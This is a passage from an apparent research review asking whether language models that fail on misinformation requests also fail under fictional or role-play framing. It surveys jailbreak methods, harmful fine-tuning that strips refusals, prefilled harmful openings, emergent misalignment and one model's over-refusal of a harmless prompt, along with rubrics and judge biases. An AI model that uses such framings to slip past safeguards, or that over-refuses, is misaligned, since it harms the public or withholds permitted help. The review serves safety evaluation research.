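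Role play may also involve more than one weakness. In Llama, the researchers replaced the output of three attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) with the output recorded without the scenario. This reduced harmful compliance by 56.2 percentage points. The instructions for the answer had their largest effect in a different component of an earlier layer, where a similar replacement reduced compliance by 33.3 points. The persona affected behaviour less than the scenario or the instructions did. This could help explain why Grok, in Modi and colleagues' test, did well with a character and badly with a fictional setting, though Grok may work quite differently from Llama.

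### One fault or two

These studies suggest the hypothesis that fictional framing may weaken a model's refusal while leaving its recognition of harm mostly intact, whereas the model may never recognise a misinformation request as harmful. The evidence for the first part of this hypothesis is moderate for professional role play in small models and weaker for fiction itself.

The second half has only indirect support. Khan and colleagues' fact-checking step reduced the number of false articles, so part of the problem may arise before the model decides whether to refuse. But the shared feature labelled "Disinformation & defamation" suggests that models recognise some misinformation requests as harmful.

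Failing to recognise harm and failing to refuse after recognising it could produce identical failure rates. Suppose a model recognises 40% of misinformation requests as harmful and refuses 90% of those it recognises. It recognises 90% of fictional fraud requests and refuses 40% of those. If it never refuses a request that it doesn't recognise as harmful, it refuses 36% of each kind. Raising recognition to 100% would increase refusals to 90% for misinformation but only to 40% for fictional fraud.

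Failures on misinformation and fictional framing could have separate causes and still be correlated across models, because handling either kind of request safely depends on refusing what the model recognises as harmful. A model that does this readily will do better on both. The correlation would be weaker if models differed mainly in how well they recognise misinformation, or in how much fictional framing weakens their refusals.

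To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to measure the same model's harm signal for direct misinformation requests and for fictional requests about another harm. They would also need to strengthen that signal at the request and see whether the model refuses more often. The table gives the results each explanation predicts.

| Measurement | Two faults: misinformation goes unrecognised, fiction weakens refusal | One fault: poor recognition | One fault: weak refusal |
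|---|---|---|---|
| Harm signal at a direct misinformation request | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Harm signal at a fictional fraud request | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Refusal after strengthening the harm signal at the request | Rises for misinformation, changes little for fiction | Rises for both | Changes little for either |

Restoring the signal at the start of the answer, as the role-play study did, would not distinguish between the three cases. This intervention acts after recognition, so it should increase refusal in all of them.

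A misinformation request also needs a harmless counterpart. A request for an article about a true claim on the same topic would work, provided the researchers first check that the model can distinguish the true claim from the false one. Otherwise, a weak harm signal could mean either that the model can't identify the claim as false or that it can but doesn't represent writing a false article as harmful.

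The studies described here cover only parts of this comparison. The role-play study measured the harm signal under framing, but its main results combine all topics. Its HarmBench requests probably include several dozen about misinformation, and analysing those separately might allow some of the comparison.

These studies also select requests in ways that make unrecognised misinformation harder to find. The role-play study analysed only requests that the model refused in plain form. Yeo and colleagues used only harm categories in which the model refused more than 80% of requests, and Joad and colleagues looked for refusal features in harmful prompts that the model had refused. If a model readily writes false articles, each of these rules will exclude most of the misinformation requests the hypothesis concerns. A proper test must include requests that the model grants when asked directly.

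For models whose weights are private, outside researchers must rely on what the model writes. They could ask the model in a separate conversation whether a request is harmful, or read its reasoning if the developer makes it available. The role-play study cites work by Qin and colleagues (2026) in which models complied with harmful role-play requests even though they noted the risk in their written reasoning. This is consistent with models recognising harm without refusing, but written reasoning doesn't necessarily reflect what determined the answer.

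Most of the internal evidence comes from open models with 2 billion to 14 billion parameters, many of them released in 2024 or earlier. Sparse autoencoders take a lot of compute to train and are available for only some models, which narrows the choice further. Joad and colleagues make no claim about models with 70 billion parameters or more, where the directions they studied might behave more independently. Gemini 3.0 Pro, which failed on health misinformation only under fictional framing, would be especially useful to examine, but Google has not published its weights.

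## Evidence from training: does changing one category change the others?

Models with different failure rates usually also differ in size, training data and developer, so a correlation between two weaknesses has many possible explanations. A training experiment rules out most of them. Researchers train several copies of one model, each on different examples, and test them all with the same prompts and judge. If a copy trained to answer requests about fraud also starts writing more misinformation, the fraud examples probably caused the change.

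These experiments usually use fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small dataset. Researchers can train a model to comply with one kind of harmful request and check whether it refuses other kinds less often. They can also train it to refuse one kind and check whether it handles the others better. We would learn more about the causes of ordinary failures from the second approach, but most of the evidence comes from the first.

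### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two explanations for why models fail to refuse. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to carry out a request that its safety training never prepared it to refuse.

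Wei and colleagues classify role-play attacks as competing objectives, because detailed instructions for playing a character conflict with refusal. One of their examples of mismatched generalisation is a request for an article in the style of a website known for fake news. The model's training data probably includes such sites, but its safety examples may never mention them.

If fictional framing works through competing objectives, it should work for many subjects, and extra safety examples about particular harms shouldn't help much. If misinformation requests succeed through mismatched generalisation, models should fail most on claims unlike those in their safety data, and more examples should fix the problem. Khan and colleagues' results loosely fit the second explanation. Llama-3.3-70B wrote far more false articles about countries and religious groups than about public figures, and safety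 training on defamation may have covered public figures.

The two accounts don't cleanly separate the two cases. A story in an unusual style may be unfamiliar to safety training and also contain competing instructions. A plain request for a false article is an instruction too, so helpfulness competes with safety there as well. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) tries to refine the two accounts but also has this problem. It gives a harmful request disguised as an educational question as an example of competing objectives, but the disguise might equally take the request outside what safety training covered.

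*Jailbroken* provides indirect evidence by comparing GPT-4 with Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play. Four published role-play attacks succeeded on up to 75% of 32 harmful prompts with GPT-4, but on at most 9% with Claude. Claude still failed on 47% of the prompts when they were placed among unrelated requests, and for every prompt, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded. Training against role play apparently didn't protect Claude against other forms of request. It may also have made Claude too strict, because Claude refused a harmless control prompt inside the same role-play frames. This evidence is only suggestive, though, because the two models came from different developers and differed in many other ways.

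### The first few words of a response

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed that safety training mainly changes how a response begins, which might be a shared cause of many failures. When they gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful requests, it began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then made the base model, which had no safety training, begin its responses with a refusal phrase. Its share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%, depending on the phrase, which suggests that a model can look safe after learning little more than how to start a refusal.

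The probability of a harmful response is the product of two others:

P(harmful response) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Suppose the opening of a harmful answer has a probability of 0.001, and the continuation has a probability of 0.9 once the opening is written. The probability of the full answer is 0.0009, so the model looks safe. If something in the prompt raises the probability of the opening to 0.8, the probability of the full answer rises to 0.72, although the continuation is no more likely than before. When Qi, Panda and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat's failure rate rose to 42.1%.

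To test the explanation, they trained the model on 256 examples of responses that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, and on ordinary harmless examples. The failure rate with five supplied tokens fell to 2.8%. The new examples did not include attacks that search automatically for text that prevents refusal, but the failure rate under such an attack also fell, from 36.5% to 18.4%.

A story normally opens by setting a scene, so fictional framing might take a model past the point where its safety training has the most effect. This is an inference, because none of these attacks used fiction. Shallow training seems to explain failures on direct misinformation requests less well, because it explains why a model keeps going after a bad start but not why it starts writing the false article instead of refusing.

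Some later work explains or extends the finding. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically how shallow training results from a base model's tendency to continue a harmful response consistently once it has begun, which leaves standard training methods only a weak signal for changing later tokens. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages suppressed unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal assessment of harm persists while it writes, and that inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn can make it refuse partway through. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) still calls deep safety training an open challenge.

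Starting with a refusal doesn't always stop a model from producing harmful content. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on harmful examples and gave it 110 harmful requests. For 32 of these, the model's probability of starting with a refusal was above 0.9, but in 22 of those 32 cases it began to refuse and then produced harmful content. Starting with a refusal had made Qi, Panda and colleagues' base models safe, but those models had not been trained on harmful answers.

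### Training a model to comply

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed how easily fine-tuning weakens refusal in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on three kinds of data and tested it on 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. In some runs they mixed in safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals. The table gives the share of responses with the highest harmfulness score.

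| Training data | Before | After | After, with safety examples mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests with compliant answers | 1.8% | 91.8% | 23.0% (100 safety examples) |
| 10 harmless examples of an obedient role | 0% | 87.3% | 13.0% (10 safety examples) |
| Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers | 5.5% | 31.8% | 19.7% (500 safety examples) |

Training on just ten harmful examples raised the harmfulness rate to 88.8%. Harmfulness rose in all 11 categories, but the examples covered a mixture of subjects, so they don't isolate the effect of any one category.

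The obedient role is more relevant to framing. Its ten training examples contained no harmful content and taught the model to describe itself as an agent that always obeys, and to answer harmless requests in that role. Before this training, the model gave no top-scoring harmful responses when harmful requests used the same role. Training on a role can therefore weaken refusal across many subjects. But the test requests also used the role, so the result doesn't show that the model would write more misinformation when asked directly.

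Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary data consistently weakened safety more for malware, economic harm, fraud and deception, and political campaigning than for other categories. Misinformation wasn't one of the categories tested, but it overlaps with deception and campaigning. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) reports a similar pattern in two newer models after training on reasoning and medical tasks. Harmful responses increased in every category, with fraud and deception among the three largest increases. If the paper numbers its categories as the benchmark does, the other two were malware and political campaigning.

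Fine-tuning weakened misinformation safeguards less in WildGuard, a classifier that screens for unsafe content. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on Alpaca, WildGuard's failure rate rose by 30 points for malware and hacking but only marginally for misinformation, where it had started at 0%. The paper suggests that WildGuard's original training covered misinformation more thoroughly. A classifier doesn't write articles, so this is weak evidence of how a chat model would behave, but it does suggest that the damage to a category depends on how well the original training covered it.

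Training on harmless data can make a model answer harmful requests, and *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) attributes this to the refusals that such training overturns. The researchers rewrote the same harmless examples to make four matched datasets, of which Llama-3.1-8B originally refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests, and trained a separate copy of the model on each. The more refusals the training overturned, the more harmful the model became on 520 harmful requests from outside the training data. Training on the original examples made no difference. This is causal evidence for general strictness, since teaching a model to stop refusing harmless requests also made it refuse harmful ones less.

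In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on one harm category at a time, with a judge model that rewarded compliance with harmful prompts from that category. The resulting models complied in nearly every category, with an average harmfulness of about 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. Scores were only slightly higher in the category used for training. The main exception was a model trained on privacy.

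A score of 4.6 is so close to the maximum of 5 that it is hard to tell which categories are most closely linked. If training on fraud weakened refusals about weapons twice as fast as refusals about misinformation, both scores could still end up near 5. Testing after each small amount of training would show which refusals weaken first.

Tian and colleagues saw equally broad effects with their coding model. Training on 300 general harmful examples raised attack success rates on three harmful-code benchmarks to between 91.6% and 98.5%, higher than either of two code-specific datasets did. The general examples might have had a larger effect because some were about hacking or because their answers were more plainly compliant, but the training data didn't have to concentrate on code to weaken refusals of harmful coding requests.

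The models in both studies could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. In Tian and colleagues' three models, a simple classifier using activations from the later layers separated the two with a score above 0.97, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kabir and Tiganj's reinforcement-trained models still judged harmful requests to be against policy. When the Qwen model was told to consider safety before answering, its harmfulness score fell from 5.00 to 1.00.

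After fine-tuning directly on harmful answers, Qwen's score fell only from 4.8 to 4.1 in response to this instruction, but Llama's fell from 4.9 to 2.5, about as much as the reinforcement-trained Llama's fall from 5.00 to 2.70. Kabir and Tiganj's claim that fine-tuned models responded much less to the instruction is therefore true of Qwen but not of Llama. Fine-tuning also damaged the models' general abilities, and Llama's accuracy on one set of science questions fell by more than 30 percentage points. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) warns that fine-tuned models can become incoherent, which makes judges' safety labels unreliable. Some apparent differences between categories after fine-tuning may therefore come from general damage.

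Training on one category of harmful request may weaken refusals in others largely because it changes how responses begin. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that training on harmful examples changed the first few tokens of responses most. When they penalised changes to the first five tokens more heavily than changes to later ones, Llama-2-7B-Chat's failure rate after training on 100 harmful examples was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under standard fine-tuning. If refusals on every subject begin in much the same way, training that removes the usual opening will weaken them all.

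### Removing weights instead of training

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for sharing in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They scored each weight w by its contribution to harmful answers:

score = w × ∂L/∂w

L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer, and ∂L/∂w is how fast L changes with the weight w. Setting w to zero changes L by about minus the score. For a weight of 0.5 and a slope of −0.2, the score is 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.1, so removing the weight raises L by about 0.1 and makes the harmful answer roughly 10% less likely. Orgad and colleagues removed the weights with the most negative scores, except those that mattered for ordinary tasks.

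Removing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights sharply reduced harmful output. Removing weights identified from one harm category also reduced harmful output in others, even though the researchers had excluded requests that belonged to both. For example, they left out requests for malware that steals personal data when testing whether removing the malware weights affected privacy violations.

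The altered models also refused more harmless requests. Greater strictness can't fully explain the drop in harmful output, though, because it still fell sharply when the researchers had disabled refusal. Models therefore seem to use some of the same mechanisms across categories, both to produce harmful answers and to refuse. The five test categories were adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy, so applying the result to misinformation is an extrapolation.

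### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also make a model misbehave when nobody has asked for anything harmful. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and personal finance. The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each field and paired them with answers that were either obviously or subtly wrong. Every set of wrong advice caused more misalignment than the insecure code, and the subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than the obvious ones.

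These results differ from refusal weakness. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a typical test, which asks 56 open-ended questions and has GPT-4o score the answers for alignment. Answers scoring below 30 count as misaligned. In such answers, the model might volunteer harmful advice or say that it wants power. The test doesn't measure how often the model grants harmful requests, so a model could do badly on it and still refuse to write a phishing email, or comply with every harmful request and still give decent answers to ordinary questions.

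Training on false advice seems to affect honesty. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on MASK, an honesty test, from 56.3% to 46.2%. But giving a user false advice is different from helping a user deceive other people. Khan and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B on requests for false articles, so researchers could repeat their test after this training to see whether compliance rises.

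The effect also depends on what else is in the training data. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six models on bad financial, sporting or medical advice, with ordinary chat data making up half of each dataset. Only one model became significantly misaligned, at 18%. Developers usually train on mixed data, so accidental misalignment may be less common than experiments using only bad advice suggest. Orgad and colleagues report that different narrow datasets produce misalignment through some of the same weights. In most cases, removing the weights identified with one dataset before training on another reduced the resulting misalignment.

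### Safety training with something left out

Researchers can test whether safety training transfers by leaving out one category or framing and then testing the model on it. Safety training seems to transfer fairly well between subjects. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) removed privacy examples from the safety data for LLaVA, a model that accepts images as well as text, and the model still learned to behave safely on kinds of harm missing from its training. *SafeSwitch* (2025) used examples from only one of two benchmarks to train a component that produces refusals, and the component still made the model safer on unfamiliar kinds of request. Training on SORRY-Bench transferred better than training on the other benchmark, probably because its requests are more varied, and training on both worked best.

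Safety training may carry over less easily when the form of a request changes. In the LLaVA study, text-only safety examples improved the model's handling of written requests but weren't sufficient for requests with images. *CHASE* (2026) obtained broader protection by training on varied rewordings found by another model than by training on fixed attack templates. This suggests that training on some framings can protect against others if the examples are varied enough.

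*aiXamine* (2026) argues that safety training behaves like overfitting, where a model learns its training examples but not the general rule. It reports an average gap of 47.0 points between categories of jailbreak, compared with 16.8 points between categories in its ordinary safety tests. This fits the idea that form matters more than subject, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a gap between attacks doesn't show whether the models that resist one attack also resist another. The tests also didn't vary the training, so they can't show that training caused the gaps.

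When a model already refuses, a few examples may be enough to keep it refusing. Tian and colleagues used eight fixed safety examples to protect models during harmful fine-tuning. On average, the attack success rate was 72 points lower than without the defence, and the models refused only 2.73% of harmless requests on a test of over-refusal. Because these examples preserved something the models had already learned, they might do much less for a model that had never learned to refuse to write false articles.

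None of these experiments left misinformation or fictional framing out of training and then tested the model on it, and there may be no published experiment that does. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares training mixtures that omit either a harm domain or a form of request. Researchers could apply the same method here by training one copy of a text model without misinformation examples and another without fictionally framed ones.

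### Shared weights and separate causes

Even perfect spillover wouldn't show that two ordinary failures have the same cause. In the earlier example, a model recognises 40% of misinformation requests as harmful and refuses 90% of those, while it recognises 90% of fictional fraud requests as harmful and refuses 40% of those. It refuses 36% of each kind, but it usually fails on misinformation because it doesn't recognise the harm, and on fictional fraud because it complies despite recognising the harm. Suppose harmful fine-tuning makes the model a tenth as likely to refuse a request it recognises as harmful. Both refusal rates fall to 3.6% because training has damaged a refusal step that the two kinds of request share, even though the original failures had different causes.

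Training a model to fix one failure can distinguish these cases better, particularly when the other failure remains. If researchers taught this model to recognise every misinformation request, it would refuse 90% of them but still only 36% of the fictional fraud requests. Training that improved refusals in one category and left the other unchanged would be good evidence of separate weaknesses, as long as the model had room to improve on both.

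If training on one category also improves refusals in the other, the result is harder to interpret. The model may simply have become stricter, so researchers would have to check whether it also refuses more true articles and harmless stories. Or the training may have strengthened the shared refusal step without addressing the original cause. Suppose a model recognises 40% of misinformation requests and 90% of fictional fraud requests, and training on misinformation examples raises its chance of refusing a recognised request from 90% to 99% for misinformation and from 40% to 80% for fictional fraud. Overall refusals would rise from 36% to about 40% for misinformation, and from 36% to 72% for fictional fraud. Fictional fraud would improve more, even though the training didn't include it, because the model's main problem with misinformation is failing to recognise it.

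## Rules, taxonomies and judges as an explanation of the pattern

Developers train models to fix only what they regard as failures, and they may allow some responses that testers label unsafe. Scores also depend on how testers sort requests into categories and who labels the responses. Any of these could make failures on misinformation and fictional framing look linked even if they have no common cause in the models.

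### What OpenAI's rules allow

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) shows how much a developer can permit. It is a public set of rules for the behaviour of the company's models, and each rule has a level of authority. Users and the companies that build on OpenAI's models can't override rules at the highest levels, but they can override many of the others.

When a user asks for role play or creative writing, the model should "comply without attempting to impose an objective point of view". The limits on this depend on the harm. OpenAI forbids detailed steps for illicit or dangerous activities in any context, and treats disguised versions of forbidden content the same as plain ones. It bans sexual content involving minors "whether fictional or real", but erotica and extreme gore can be acceptable in an artistic context.

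The rule for political persuasion depends on the audience. A model may write a speech arguing that everyone should vote for a candidate, but not a letter that plays on one neighbour's insecurities or posts aimed at the economic fears of young British adults. The rule is the same whether or not the arguments are true.

The list of disallowed content covers dangerous information, targeted political manipulation, copyright, privacy, sexual content, extremism, hate and abuse, but has no entry for misinformation. Other rules would stop some false articles, such as one that demeans a religious group or one for a user who has mentioned a plan to commit fraud. OpenAI also makes a general commitment not to let people use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to erode participation in civic life. But none of this clearly forbids an article that gives a false jobs figure and isn't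 aimed at any particular audience.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes truthfulness as a default that explicit instructions can override. A request for an article asserting a false claim is an explicit instruction, though OpenAI may not have had text meant for third parties in mind.

OpenAI's usage policies prohibit scams and spam, but the company finds these hard to prevent through the model's behaviour because the harm depends on what people do with the text afterwards. So it deals with them mainly at the system level, where it can monitor accounts or block requests. The same reasoning would apply to a false article or a phishing email in a novel. A benchmark that only labels a model's answers can't measure this enforcement.

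The usage policies also prohibit political campaigning, which may explain why, in Kanke's test, GPT-5.5 refused every request from a self-described political campaign, whether the claim was true or false.

Responses should be compared with the version of OpenAI's Model Spec that was in force when the tester collected them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record revisions to the Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, and the second clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

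### When models break their developers' rules

Permissive rules don't always produce failures. OpenAI's rules favour creative requests, and the October 2025 version was current when Modi and colleagues tested ChatGPT that November. ChatGPT never presented a false health claim as fact in response to 30 requests framed as fiction. It may still have written the stories, because the reviewers counted a response as safe if it wrote the story and corrected the claim.

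Models also do things their developers have told them not to do. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't fully follow the Model Spec. Training can lag behind a revision of the spec or teach the wrong behaviour by accident, and a model can learn to give the right answers for reasons that fail in new situations.

*SpecEval* (2025) measured the gap between developers' rules and their models' behavior for 16 models from six developers. Its main analysis scores a developer's model against that developer's own specification, with a model from the same developer as judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the documents set different standards and a judge from the same developer may rate the same lapses as compliant. But GPT-4.1 scored below its own average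 on avoiding political manipulation, which is close to misinformation. OpenAI's rules prohibit such manipulation, so permissive rules can't explain these failures.

### Where misinformation belongs in a taxonomy

Benchmarks differ on whether misinformation is its own category. HarmBench lists it as one of seven categories. AILuminate has twelve hazards, which Galisai and colleagues list in full, and none is called misinformation. It puts elections under specialised advice, along with finance, health and law, and makes defamation a separate hazard.

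Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *AIR-BENCH 2024*, built a taxonomy from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. It groups 314 narrow risks into 45 broader categories. Misinformation and disinformation share one category, but fraud, defamation, sowing division and deterring democratic participation each have their own.

A false report that a town has cancelled its election would probably count as misinformation in HarmBench and as election advice in AILuminate, while Zeng and colleagues might place it under deterring democratic participation. So two studies could both report a correlation involving misinformation while testing few of the same kinds of request.

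Coverage varies just as widely. Zeng and colleagues mapped three other benchmarks onto their 45 categories. HarmBench covered 12, HEx-PHI (the set of 330 requests that Qi, Zeng and colleagues used in their fine-tuning tests) covered 23, and SALAD-Bench, which combines eight older collections, covered 32. Twenty-one of the categories appeared in at most one of the three benchmarks. None of the benchmarks covered sowing division or deterring democratic participation, two of the categories closest to misinformation.

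Zeng and colleagues' taxonomy also includes political persuasion, and their main score is the share of requests that a model refuses. A model could therefore score lower for writing the kind of speech that OpenAI permits. They accept that refusing everything may not be ideal, since standards differ between uses and jurisdictions.

Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, compared the prompts in five benchmarks, including AILuminate but not HarmBench, instead of the category names. They turned each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning and grouped similar prompts. They found six clusters with a separation score of 0.47 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the boundaries were moderately clear. The benchmarks emphasized quite different topics. For example, GretelAI concentrated on privacy and WildGuardMix on self-harm.

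The named clusters cover subjects such as hate, weapons, privacy and criminal planning, and none is about misinformation. The benchmarks may still contain misinformation prompts. False claims about vaccines and about elections share little vocabulary, so a method that groups prompts by meaning could scatter them across clusters. GPT-4 also named each cluster from only a few of its prompts, so the names could leave out misinformation that a cluster contains.

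The prompts also differed in form. They were typically between 55 and 136 characters long in three of the benchmarks and over 700 in the other two, and the longer prompts have far more room for a scenario. A researcher who compares a misinformation score from one benchmark with a fraud score from another may therefore be comparing short questions with long stories. A low correlation between the scores could come from the difference in topic or the difference in prompt length.

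### How a judge can create or hide a correlation

It is tempting to think that a lenient judge will always make two scores rise and fall together. Leniency alone won't do that. Suppose a judge catches a share s of the responses that are really unsafe and wrongly flags a share f of the safe ones. If a model's true failure rate is p, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = f + (s − f)p

If s and f are the same for every model, the judge only shifts and rescales the rates. This doesn't change the correlation between two categories, apart from random error, as long as s is greater than f. The judge can create a correlation only if it is more lenient towards some models than others in both categories.

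Different scoring rules for disclaimers are one way this could happen. Zeng and colleagues' judge gives the lowest score to a response that helps with a risky task, even if it adds an ethical warning. Modi and colleagues counted a false claim as safe if it came with a disclaimer or correction. Models that differ in how often they add disclaimers will fare differently under these two rules.

In a hypothetical set of eight models, each writes either 40% or 60% of the false articles requested and either 40% or 60% of the harmful stories. Each of the four possible combinations occurs in two models, so the correlation between the two rates is zero. One model in each pair adds a disclaimer to 10% of what it writes, and the other adds one to 70%. If the scoring rule ignores disclaimers, the correlation remains zero. If responses with disclaimers don't count as failures, the first model's failure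 rates fall by 10% and the second's by 70% in both categories, and the correlation rises to 0.83.

Whether to call that correlation an artefact depends on whom disclaimers protect. A disclaimer protects someone reading the chatbot's answer, but someone who plans to post the article can delete the disclaimer first.

A strict rubric can hide a correlation. If the judge labels every story containing a false claim unsafe, and all the models write such stories, they will all have failure rates near 100%, with little variation to correlate. Random errors in a judge's labels also weaken correlations.

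The usual measure of agreement between judges and people is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-4o a separate judging prompt for each kind of risk and report a kappa of 0.86. They contrast this with 0.69 for an earlier judge that used one prompt for everything. With two labels, each used half the time, these figures would correspond to agreement on 93% and about 85% of responses. The two results come from different sets of responses, so the separate prompts may not deserve all the credit.

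For misinformation, Khan and colleagues' automated judge agreed with human labels 90% of the time, which would be a kappa of about 0.76 if the judge and the humans each labelled roughly 70% of the responses as compliance. The human reviewers in their study and in Modi and colleagues' study almost always agreed with each other, so people seem to have little trouble labelling false claims when they have a clear rule.

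Figures for fiction are harder to find. The closest come from Yang and colleagues, who allowed a third label, "disputed", for responses that reviewers couldn't settle. They applied it to 465 of 37,660 responses overall but to none of the 2,152 responses to requests nested inside stories. Fiction may therefore be easier to judge than it seems, at least for the harms in their benchmark. However, language models assigned most of the final labels. People checked only 20% of the cases where three models agreed, so a mistake that all three made could easily go uncorrected.

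Yang and colleagues also compared seven automated judges with these reference labels. No judge both caught the most unsafe responses and raised the fewest false alarms. The paper cites an earlier audit, *Know Thy Judge*, in which the style of a response affected how often judges missed harm. If a judge misses more harm in literary prose, models that write more literary stories will look safer under fictional framing. They would also look safer on misinformation only if their false articles were written in a style in which the judge tended to miss harm.

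An overall kappa doesn't show whether a judge's errors are concentrated in a few models. A judge could agree with people 93% of the time and still make most of its errors on two models, in both categories.

### A false news report in a novel

Suppose a user asks for a chapter in which a reporter files a false story that the town has cancelled its election. The table shows how four possible responses would be rated under OpenAI's October 2025 rules and under Yang and colleagues' rubric, which is based on whether a response reproduces harmful meaning in any form. Their policy categories don't include misinformation, so the table uses a hypothetical policy under which false election notices count as harmful.

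| Response | OpenAI's rules | Yang and colleagues' rubric |
|---|---|---|
| A chapter that prints the whole report | Probably allowed | Unsafe |
| The same chapter, with a scene in which an editor exposes the report as fake | Allowed | Safe if the scene clearly frames the report as false, otherwise disputed |
| A chapter that describes the report and the town's reaction but doesn't print it | Allowed | Safe |
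| The whole report, for a user who has mentioned plans to post it before the vote | Not allowed | Unsafe |

The real disagreement is in the first row. Under OpenAI's rules, the chapter is creative writing with no target audience and no stated bad intent. A strict reader could invoke the commitment on civic participation, but that commitment concerns how people use the models, and writing a novel doesn't obviously fall under it. Under the other rubric, the story makes no difference because it still contains the full false notice. In the last row, the user's stated plan is enough to require a refusal, because OpenAI tells its models to refuse when a user indicates illicit intent, and deceiving voters about an election is illegal in many places.

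The same difference in principle appears with translation. OpenAI tells its models to translate or paraphrase certain restricted text that a user supplies, because the user already has it. But Yang and colleagues label a faithful translation of harmful text unsafe, because it reproduces the harmful meaning.

In the invented figures at the start, models A and B each failed on 45% of fictional misinformation requests, all of which asked for the complete article. Both rates would stay at 45% under the second rubric but could fall close to zero under the first. A tester who scores the article as if it stood alone is therefore using the second, stricter rubric.

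### How much the rules could explain

The rules could explain much of the high compliance with requests for false articles. If other developers' rules resemble OpenAI's, many of these articles don't clearly break any rule. But the rules can produce a correlation across models only if they differ between developers, and if developers with more lenient rules about false claims also have more lenient rules about fiction.

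The evidence from fictional and other indirect requests fits this explanation poorly. In Galisai and colleagues' test, rewriting requests increased failures for every hazard, and models failed on more than half of the rewritten requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI forbids detailed steps in this area whatever the context, and other major developers are very unlikely to allow them in a theological debate. Failure rates also varied widely among OpenAI's own models. However, the highest rate was for an open-weight model, and OpenAI wrote the Model Spec for the models that power its own products.

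Written rules therefore probably explain only a small part of any link between failures on misinformation and failures on fictional framing. They could explain more for harms where artistic context matters, such as sexual content, or where the developer relies on controls outside the model, as OpenAI does with scams.

Relabeling the collected responses under each developer's own rules, as they stood at the time, would check this directly. If most of the failures disappear, the original test largely measured a difference between the tester's rules and the developer's.

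Scoring each model by its own developer's rules can create a correlation between the two kinds of failure, even when the models behave identically. For example, two developers' models might each write 60% of the false articles and 60% of the fictional reports requested. If one developer allows both kinds of content and the other forbids both, the first model fails 0% of the time in each category and the second fails 60% of the time in each.

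Researchers should therefore also calculate the correlation using only requests that every developer clearly forbids, and label all the responses under one rubric. If the correlation remains among those requests, permissive rules can't be its cause. If it disappears, permissive rules might be the cause, provided that enough requests remain to measure the correlation reliably. Few misinformation requests may qualify, perhaps only those involving defamation, targeted political manipulation and false claims that serve a stated fraud.

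## Designing evaluations and choosing models when failures are correlated

A crossed test puts every harm category into every framing and gives the same prompts to every model. Xie and colleagues' benchmark already crosses topics with rewordings, but to find out whether models that fail on misinformation also fail on fictional framing, a tester would need to add harmless versions of the prompts, several responses to each prompt and more than one judge.

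### A crossed test

Suppose a tester chooses six harm categories, including misinformation and fraud, and writes 80 harmful goals for each. The tester then writes each goal in four framings: a direct request, a request for a story that contains the complete article or email, a role for the model to play, and an indirect request without fiction. Each prompt also has a harmless counterpart with the same form.

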